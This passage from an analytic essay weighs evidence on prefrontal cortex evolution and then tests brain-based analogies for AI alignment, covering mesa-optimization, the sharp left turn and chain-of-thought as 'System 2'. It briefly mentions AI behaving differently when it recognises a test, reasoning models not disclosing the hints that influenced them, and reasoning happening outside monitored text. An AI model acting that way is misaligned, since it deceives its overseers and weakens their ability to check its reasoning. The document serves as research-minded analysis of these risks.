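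This criticism looks right. *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates* (Donahue, Glasser and colleagues, 2018) also found that the shortcut misses a lot of prefrontal cortex, especially in humans. With better borders, the prefrontal share of the cortex was up to 1.9 times as large in humans as in macaques, and 1.2 times as large as in chimpanzees. But these figures are again shares, and three species are too few to establish what share to expect in a primate with a human-sized brain.

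Borders can change neuron counts even more. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes a study that put 34 percent of cortical neurons in the frontal lobe and 85 percent of those in the prefrontal cortex. By that count, the prefrontal cortex has 29 percent of all cortical neurons, compared with 8 percent in the other count. The researchers had counted neighbouring areas that help prepare movements as part of the prefrontal cortex.

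The two sides also compared the prefrontal cortex with different parts of the brain. Barton and Venditti asked whether it had outgrown other brain structures in general. Smaers and colleagues compared it with specific areas linked to it, such as the primary visual cortex, the motor areas of the frontal lobe, and other association areas, which combine information from several sources. They argue that this takes account of how information passes from the senses to the prefrontal cortex. But the ratio between two areas also rises when the second grows less than the rest of the brain. If the visual cortex grew little because human eyes are no bigger than a chimpanzee's, the prefrontal cortex would look large by comparison, but its size might still be ordinary for the brain as a whole.

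When Smaers and colleagues made the broader comparison, with the rest of the cortex, their own measurements of grey matter narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061). Older measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann gave a much clearer result (p = 0.007), but they cover only nine species. The scaling rule is also hard to extend to people. A human brain is about 14 times as heavy as a rhesus monkey's, so raising the exponent b by just 0.1 raises the expected size of the human prefrontal cortex by about 30 percent.

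*Evolutionary Specializations of the Human Prefrontal Cortex* suggests how both sides could be partly right. The human brain's lobes are in much the same proportions as an ape's, but within each lobe the association areas have expanded, most of all in the prefrontal cortex. *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks* compared scans from 29 chimpanzees and 30 people, and its results fit this fairly well. Parts of the frontal cortex were about four times as large in people, but a parietal area towards the back of the brain was 3.7 times as large. The main motor area was only 1.3 times as large.

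Estimates of when the prefrontal cortex expanded differ more than estimates of its size. Smaers and colleagues trace its first exceptional expansion relative to the visual cortex to the ancestors of all great apes, 19 to 15 million years ago, with a further expansion relative to other association areas after humans split from chimpanzees. *Evolutionary Specializations of the Human Prefrontal Cortex* places the enlargement most likely within the last 200,000 years. The prefrontal cortex may have grown in several stages, but nobody can yet say whether most of that growth came before or after our ancestors became human, and even with a firm date we wouldn't know what goals the animals' plans served.

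### Thoughts leave no fossils

In 1998 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin argued that we might never know what planning evolved to do. Downes's *Evolution of Mind(s)* describes the evidence Lewontin required for explaining a mental ability by natural selection. Researchers must show that our ancestors differed in the ability, that they inherited some of the difference, and that those with more of the ability left more offspring because of it. Nobody can measure how well people planned 300,000 years ago, or whether better planners had more children as a result.

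Researchers cannot run breeding experiments on people, and comparisons with other species are difficult because even chimpanzees last shared an ancestor with us around 7 million years ago. Lewontin concluded that most accounts of how human thinking evolved were "pure speculation and inventive stories". *Can we know the evolution of human cognition?* (2012) recounts that he told readers who still wanted an answer that they would have to do without one.

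Calling an ability a by-product doesn't help much. Downes describes the biologist George Williams's suggestion that advanced thinking might be a side effect of selection for children who could understand simple warnings about fires or rivers. Lewontin would reply that somebody must then produce the same evidence about understanding warnings.

Fossil skulls preserve the size of the brain and some of its surface. According to *A Brain for Speech*, brain volume rose from about 500 cubic centimetres in australopithecines, early relatives of humans, to more than 1,000 in late *Homo erectus* and up to about 1,500 in Neanderthals and modern humans. But the skulls reveal little about planning. Bruner (2017), in *Language, Paleoneurology, and the Fronto-Parietal System*, writes that many researchers have claimed to see frontal lobe evolution in fossils, but that there is no clear fossil evidence of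 it. The folds at the front have followed a similar pattern in all human species for at least two million years. *Interpreting sulci on hominin endocasts* identifies one frontal groove as more promising, which differs between apes and humans and leaves a readable mark inside australopithecine skulls. Even so, a groove is very indirect evidence of mental ability.

The philosopher Subrena Smith raises a different difficulty in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?* (2019), which she calls the matching problem. Evolutionary psychologists explain present behavior by mental mechanisms that helped our ancestors survive. Smith argues they must show that a present-day mechanism corresponds to an ancestral one, descends from it, and still does the same job. She thinks they have no way to do this, and concludes that evolutionary psychology, as its supporters now understand it, is impossible.

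Several different histories could explain why the gym-goer stays in bed, and her behavior would look the same under each. She may have inherited a mechanism for resting when possible from ancestors who needed to save energy. But her ancestors may have had no such mechanism, or her tendency to rest may have a different origin, such as a habit she learned as a student.

### What comparisons and genes can recover

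Comparisons between species can sometimes supply the evidence that Smith asks for. They answer Smith better than a reply published by ProSocial World, which points out that a hypothesis can be true even if nobody can collect the evidence to test it, but gives no reason to believe such a hypothesis.

*What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* sets three conditions for claiming that an ability first appeared in the early members of a group. Diverse branches of the group must have the ability and produce it with the same inherited machinery. Relatives outside the group must lack it, produce it differently, or have related machinery that early members of the group probably repurposed to produce it. The ability must also have been useful to the animals that first had it.

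Cisek's evidence about vision provides a test case. Lampreys and rodents both have midbrain circuits for turning towards an object and for escaping from one. The amphioxus, a small relative of vertebrates that resembles their worm-like ancestor, has the escape circuit and flees from shadows. Early vertebrates therefore probably added visual approach to an older escape response. Their need to catch food makes the third condition plausible, but this explanation could also be one of Lewontin's "inventive stories". Cisek accepts a similar limit, writing that researchers can infer how a lineage changed even if they can't know exactly why.

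Statistical models can also estimate the behavior of animals that nobody has seen. *A framework for studying behavioral evolution by reconstructing ancestral repertoires* does this for the ancestors of six fruit fly species by treating evolution as a random walk along the family tree. In a simple version, if n separate lines descend from one ancestor that lived t million years ago, the typical error in estimating a trait of that ancestor is:

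error = s × √(t / n)

Here s is how far the trait usually drifts in a million years. For humans and chimpanzees, t is 7 and n is 2, so the error is about 1.9 times s. Ten surviving lines would reduce the error to 0.8 times s. More distant apes and monkeys help a little, but Lewontin was right that having few close relatives is a handicap. The model also can't recover an ability that appeared only after the split and left no trace in any other living species.

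Genes provide some evidence about that period. Certain stretches of DNA hardly changed in other animals for a very long time and then changed quickly in the human line. *Genetic mapping and evolutionary analysis of human-expanded cognitive networks* found that genes associated with these stretches are especially active in the parts of the cortex that expanded most. Smaers and colleagues report that genes involved in building connections between neurons reach their peak activity in the human prefrontal cortex about five years after birth, compared with a few months in chimpanzees and macaques.

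Rapid change can be a sign of natural selection, so this evidence partly meets Lewontin's demand without data on how many children ancient people had. But other processes can also speed up changes in DNA, and a gene that affects the growth of the cortex may affect many abilities. The genetic evidence makes it likely that a longer childhood and a larger association cortex were important in human evolution. It doesn't show that selection favoured planning, let alone planning that serves older drives.

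Smith's problem is easiest to solve for mechanisms that many living animals share. In worms, molluscs and vertebrates, for example, dopamine is related to feeding and encourages animals to search nearby for more food. Researchers can check this in each species, so it is plausible that dopamine's role corresponds across them and that they inherited it from a common ancestor. However, Cisek thinks that dopamine later gained other functions in vertebrates, including signalling reward. Even one of the best-preserved chemical signals has therefore probably changed its function, and a researcher who assumed otherwise would misunderstand much of what it does in people.

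### Whether the new part evolved to serve the old

Early vertebrates had forerunners of the hypothalamus, brainstem and cortex that worked together, which is about as certain as any claim about brains half a billion years old. It is also well established that the cortex later expanded enormously in mammals and that people have far more cortical neurons than monkeys do. The old table of System 1 and System 2 features is less well supported where it describes deliberate thought as recent and uniquely human, because rats that stop pressing a lever once they no longer want the food it delivers are using a simple form of planning.

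The essay's claim that "the new part evolved to serve the old" is not safe to make in the sense intended. In another sense it is trivial, since natural selection keeps an organ only if the whole animal does well enough to reproduce. By that standard, the cortex and the hypothalamus serve each other, and the liver serves both.

On Cisek's account, the forebrain may well have begun as an extension of an older system for meeting bodily needs. The forerunner of the hypothalamus is older than the forebrain, and Cisek describes the hypothalamus as the top-level controller of the animal's general state. The forebrain grew out of the upper part of the early hypothalamus and helped the animal find what its body needed. His map of the brain's basic plan places the whole neocortex in a subdivision of the hypothalamus. But an extension isn't a second agent, and at no point in this history did a planner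 with its own aims have to win an overseer's trust. If the reconstruction is right, it fits Byrnes's picture of connected gears better than the essay's picture of a negotiation.

Selection also changed the older brain while the cortex improved, though the essay treats the older brain as fixed. Human parents look after a child for years, whereas many lizards lay their eggs and leave. If Byrnes is right that parents' attachment to their children starts in the hypothalamus and brainstem, the "old" part of a human brain must contain drives that no early vertebrate had.

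## Whether a lesson from the brain carries over to AI, and how strongly

Natural selection shaped the gym-goer's genes over hundreds of millions of years, and her brain then learned from experience for a few decades. People have compared AI training with both processes. Engineers choose a network, whose behavior depends on a huge number of adjustable weights, and a signal that scores what the network does. A computer then repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the score. Whether the human example should worry or encourage those engineers depends largely on which process training resembles.

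### Evolution as training, or a lifetime as training

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) warns that training, which searches for a network that scores well, may find one that itself searches for plans to achieve some goal. Nothing guarantees that this goal matches the score. Humans are a familiar example. Natural selection favors traits that spread an organism's genes, and it produced humans, who can plan. But people plan careers, friendships and holidays, and hardly any of them try to leave as many descendants as possible.

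Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, use the same comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A taste for sugar helped our ancestors find energy-rich food, but some people now buy drinks sweetened with sucralose, which supplies almost no energy. An observer who knew only what natural selection had favored would have been unlikely to predict this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI to want things just as far from what its makers intended.

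Pope thinks natural selection is the wrong process to compare with AI training. Selection slightly changes which genes are common, but it never adjusts the connections in a brain. Each new brain starts learning afresh, and most of what it learns is lost when it dies. Engineers usually train a network by gradient descent, which works out how a small change to each weight would affect the score, changes all the weights accordingly, and keeps the result. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarises Pope as claiming that current training is more like one continuous lifetime.

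| In AI training | If evolution is the match | If a lifetime is the match |
|---|---|---|
| What changes at each step | the genes in a population | the connections in one brain |
| What guides the changes | how many descendants survive | inborn rewards, such as a sweet taste |
| Who plays the engineers' part | nobody | natural selection, which supplied the learning rules and the rewards |

A couple who use contraception can support three different lessons. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection trained humans to reproduce but produced minds that avoid reproducing, so AI training may go wrong in the same way. Pope replies that no brain was ever rewarded for spreading its genes. The couple learned to want sex and companionship because those were rewarding, much as anyone who knew the rewards would expect. He also argues that a brain that grows up in a city is a new training run on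 different data, rather than a mind that trained on the savannah and now has to cope with cities.

The contraception example supports a third lesson in Byrnes's theory, which compares genes to computer code written by an engineer, including the code for rewards. If that engineer wanted descendants and wrote a reward for sex, contraception shows how easily a reward can fail to serve its purpose. All three lessons rest on the same facts about the couple. Further research on their brains couldn't show which lesson applies to AI, because that depends on how engineers train it.

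Pope is largely right about current methods. Gradient descent directly changes the network that will do the work, whereas natural selection can't directly change a brain. But he goes too far in concluding that human evolution is no evidence about AI. Hubinger and colleagues need only one case in which a process that selected for one thing produced a planner that wanted another, and humans are such a case whatever the mechanism, though one case doesn't show how often this happens. Comparing training with a human lifetime is also less reassuring than it seems. In Pope's own shard theory, people don't end up wanting the reward that shaped them, so an engineer who intended an AI to pursue its reward could end up with one that pursues something else.

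### Whether AI will repeat the human leap

The same disagreement affects forecasts of how suddenly AI might become dangerous. Soares calls it a "sharp left turn" when an AI's abilities rapidly extend to many new fields but its alignment does not. Humans seem to offer a precedent, since they went from stone tools to spacecraft with little change in their brains.

Pope attributes this leap to culture. If a brain makes two small updates a second for 20 years, it makes more than 1.2 billion updates in the time selection takes to change the genes once. Before culture, he argues, each generation's learning was lost when it died. Even if culture saved only one part in 10,000, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster than genetic change. AI companies don't run billions of learning steps and then throw the results away, so Pope sees no similar waste for an AI to suddenly exploit. He thinks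 progress could speed up if AI systems help with AI research or find their own training data, but that engineers can study both processes in advance on existing systems.

This argument depends on knowing why the human leap happened. Many young animals learn by imitating their parents, so some learning already passed between generations before human culture. Fire, language or better cooperation may have mattered more than how much one generation could pass to the next. If the cause is uncertain, it's hard to be sure that AI development has no counterpart to it. AI development may even have a counterpart to the loss of learning between generations. If a language model works out something new in one conversation, it normally can't use it in the next unless somebody saves the result or trains the model on it.

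In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes also argues that human evolution is "not a great analogy" for the development of an AI with general intelligence, but he does not draw Pope's conclusion. He instead imagines an intelligent designer called Ev, who sets up humanity's starting conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years. Like an engineer, Ev can choose people's inborn rewards in advance. But people keep learning while Ev is away, and they can develop a science without a teacher because they can judge whether ideas fit together.

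Ev's absence makes supervision the central issue. An AI that learns mostly from examples people have checked differs greatly from one that spends a long time developing its own ideas. Byrnes thinks this difference explains part of the disagreement about whether alignment will keep up with ability, and he is mostly pessimistic. His version is the most useful of the three because engineers can find out and change how much an AI learns between checks, whereas nobody can find out how a different upbringing would have affected the first humans.

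### Calling written reasoning "System 2"

Language models raise a similar matching problem, because AI researchers often describe them with Kahneman's labels. A language model produces text one token at a time, each depending on the text before it. Models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and companies now train "reasoning models" to do this before answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a direct answer System 1 thinking and a step-by-step method System 2 thinking.

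*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) applies the labels differently. It classes ordinary language models as System 2 because they produce tokens in sequence, and reserves System 1 for programs that go straight from input to decision, such as spam filters. A chatbot that answers "Paris" without visible reasoning is therefore System 2 in this work and System 1 in the other. Neither work is factually wrong, since each defines its terms by how a program computes. But a reader who carried over the rest of the old table, such as "unconscious" or "shared with other animals", would reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot depending on which work's label they used.

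Roitman's practical argument doesn't depend on psychology. An engineer could estimate how likely an email is to be spam by asking a language model for a yes or no many times, but it can take 385 runs to get within 5 percentage points of the model's underlying rate of saying yes. A suitable classifier gives a probability in one run. Roitman accordingly presents the two names as a "conceptual analogy", not as a claim that networks work like human minds. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) similarly calls the dual-process framework a "useful metaphor" for language models, and notes that recent models have become better at logic even without an explicit System 2 mechanism.

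Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, call the parallel "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that models may respond as people do without computing their responses the same way. They tested this with 3,600 AI agents, each buying six products in a simulated online grocery. Some agents saw a shop with default choices, a nudge thought to work automatically on people. Others saw a cue based on social influence, which is thought to work through reflection. A control group saw neither. The agents ran on six models, with reasoning either off or set to high.

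Both nudges changed what the agents bought. With more reasoning, the defaults had less effect and the social cue had more, roughly as dual-process theory would predict. The defaults weakened mainly in the companies' larger models, and the social cue strengthened mainly in their smaller ones. Perhaps a model that writes more about a page gives more weight to anything on it that looks like a reason. If programs without human working memory can produce this pattern, the same pattern in people is weaker evidence that working memory causes it.

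*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) reports a more direct test. If written reasoning works like System 2 in the popular account, more of it should reduce bias. Kraishan gave seven models 30 management decisions, each in two versions that differed only in something that should not matter, such as an irrelevant number. The bias score is the change in the average answer between the two versions, divided by the length of the scale. It is positive if the answer moves in the same direction as people's answers do. For example, if the number moves the average from 5.0 to 6.6 on a scale from 1 to 11, the score is 1.6 / 10 = 0.16.

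That is about the average score Kraishan found for anchoring, the tendency to drift towards a number just seen. The score for the framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains or losses, was in the opposite direction, at −0.34. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models without reasoning, and no model's bias reliably shrank as it wrote more. Telling the models to restate the numbers before answering slightly lowered anchoring on all five questions that tested it, but with so few questions this could be chance (p = .057).

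The test covered a limited range of reasoning lengths and used only five questions for each bias. One model wrote about 117 tokens of reasoning whatever limit Kraishan requested, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 on any question. Within those limits, the results are good evidence against treating longer reasoning as a cure for bias. They are weaker evidence against the careful version of dual-process theory, because Evans and Stanovich never claimed that Type 2 thinking is usually correct. The popular account doesn't fit people very well either, since their accuracy on such problems falls only moderately when they have little chance to reflect.

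*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports tests of whether models can work out what other people believe. A model without built-in reasoning, which the paper likens to System 1, could beat a reasoning model after a simple instruction to think step by step. This is another awkward result for the comparison, because a model that follows this instruction is no longer doing System 1 thinking by the usual definition. The paper recommends that models learn when to think and for how long, instead of always thinking more. People also have to decide when and how long to think, and De Neys's uncertainty formula is an attempt to describe how they do it.

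In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) reject the parallel between a model's step-by-step reasoning and System 2. They describe that reasoning as "more of the same generation", not a separate system that checks it. This is true in the sense that the same network produces the steps and the answer, one token at a time. But they don't think people have a separate System 2 either, following Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that human reasoning is a kind of intuition about reasons. Chuma and colleagues support their view with a computer memory they designed. When it corrects every clash between stored records, anyone can retrace its steps exactly, but it can no longer rank one path above another. This is a property of one unusual memory, and language models may not share it.

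A more promising comparison draws on Sotala's account of human deliberation as a series of nearly automatic steps linked by working memory. If that account is right, the text a model writes could serve as its working memory. To multiply 17 by 24, a model can write that 10 × 24 is 240 and 7 × 24 is 168, then read both numbers back and add them to get 408. The model produces every line with the same kind of step, and the written record makes the harder calculation possible. However, a person can hold only a few things in mind at once, while a model can refer back to thousands of words.

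Longer text can also help a model when the added text contains no reasoning. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, added strings of meaningless characters, such as spaces and full stops, just before a model had to answer. The strings gave the network more positions at which to compute. They raised the accuracy of one small model by up to 12.4 percentage points, although larger models gained much less and very long strings did harm. Earlier researchers found that replacing a model's written steps with filler made it less accurate, so the content of the steps matters too.

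A person reading a model's chain of thought can't assume it shows everything that led to the answer. Kraishan cites a study in which reasoning models mentioned the hints that had influenced them less than half the time, much like the people who defended their choices in Wason and Evans's card experiment. Models are also increasingly able to solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) links this ability to better basic training. An engineer who calls the written text "System 2" may think that reading it is enough to supervise the model's deliberation, but some of that deliberation may happen outside the text.

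### How much mechanism each use needs

Kraishan's prediction failed, but the analogy was still useful because it suggested an experiment. Kraishan says it "earns its keep as a hypothesis generator". An argument from the brain can be strong enough to suggest experiments but far too weak for another purpose.

| Use of the argument | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting an idea to test | No firm knowledge of the brain | Longer reasoning might reduce a model's bias |
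| Showing that something is possible | Proof that it has happened, but no mechanism | An intelligent being can care about a much weaker one |
| Warning of a failure | A rough cause, and a reason to think AI might share it | A reward can miss the purpose behind it |
| Supplying a design | Enough of the procedure to build it, and tests of the result | An artificial version of the circuits behind compassion |
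| Assuring safety | The mechanism, the conditions under which it fails, and evidence that the AI will avoid them | Evolution has already solved alignment |

Engineers can test an idea by experiment, so it needs no support from neuroscience. They could even get a good idea from a false theory of the brain. The danger is that they might later treat the idea's origin as evidence that it works.

An existence proof needs a true example, but we don't need to understand how the example works. But the conclusion should be no broader than the example. Parents who care for a helpless child live among equals, so their care doesn't prove that a being without equals could care for the helpless.

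A warning can reasonably rest on weaker evidence than a promise of safety because a mistaken warning does less harm. Engineers who test for a failure that turns out to be impossible in AI lose some time and money, but if they rely on a safeguard that works only in animals, they may release a dangerous system before they discover the mistake. More specific warnings need stronger evidence. Human evolution is enough to show that a trained mind can end up with the wrong goal, but showing that this will happen to nearly every AI would require evidence of a cause that evolution and AI training share.

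A design needs much more detail, although engineers don't have to copy the whole brain. DeepMind's Atari system borrowed the idea of replaying past experience without reproducing an animal's memory, and engineers could tell from its scores whether this worked. They can't test compassion as easily as skill at a game, because an AI might behave kindly only when it recognises a test. They would therefore need to understand the mechanism behind compassion better before relying on it.

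Safety requires the most knowledge because it depends on how the AI behaves in situations nobody has tested. An engineer would need to know what keeps people's planning connected to their drives, and when that connection breaks, as it sometimes does in addiction. The engineer would then have to show that the AI has the same mechanism and will stay within the conditions where that mechanism works, even as the AI becomes more capable. Even a complete account of the brain would answer only the questions about people.

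### Two numerical illustrations

Two examples with invented numbers show how quickly confidence can fall in a long argument, and how little one observation may add. The argument that evolution has already solved alignment had five premises, about the brain's two parts, their history, the newer part's aims, the mechanism behind them and the likeness to AI. If each has a probability of 0.8 and they are independent, the probability that all five are true is:

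0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

So someone who finds every premise fairly convincing should still think the argument probably fails. If the probabilities of the two premises about the brain's history and the likeness to AI drop to 0.6, the result is 0.8³ × 0.6² ≈ 0.18. Neither figure is the probability that alignment is easy, since it could be easy for reasons unrelated to evolution.

Multiplying the premises' separate probabilities gives too low a result, because the premises support one another. For example, the newer part of the brain can't have evolved under the older part's control unless the brain has an older and a newer part. If each of these two premises has a probability of 0.8, the probability that both are true is also 0.8, not the 0.64 that multiplying gives. The probability that all five premises are true then rises from 0.33 to 0.41. If all five were true or false together,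 it would be 0.8.

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises as if they were independent gives too high a result when the truth of one premise makes another less likely. For example, researchers might discover that the mechanism works only because the cortex and the hypothalamus share a body. This would confirm that the mechanism exists but make AI look less like the brain. One way to avoid assuming independence is to estimate the probability of each premise as if all the earlier ones were true, and then multiply those estimates. This is difficult because people tend to judge each premise separately.

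The other example concerns a single observation, that most people care about someone weaker than themselves. Suppose this has a probability of 0.9 if alignment is easy and 0.6 if it is hard. The second number is high because a species that raises helpless young would probably evolve such care in either case. Someone who starts with even odds should then update to:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

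The observation raises the probability only from 50 to 60 percent. Ten independent observations of the same strength would raise it to 98 percent. But ten kind people are far from independent, and so are Pope's billions of experiments. Treating them as independent makes the estimate too high.

The same calculation makes the dispute about evolution more precise. Pope says that people's indifference to spreading their genes is no evidence about AI. That amounts to saying the indifference was equally likely whether or not AI training tends to produce the wrong goals. If its probability is 0.9 in both cases, even odds stay even. Yudkowsky and Soares must think it was considerably more likely if training does tend to produce the wrong goals. To find out who is right, researchers would have to compare how natural selection and gradient descent produce goals, but they can repeat only gradient descent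 with one thing changed.
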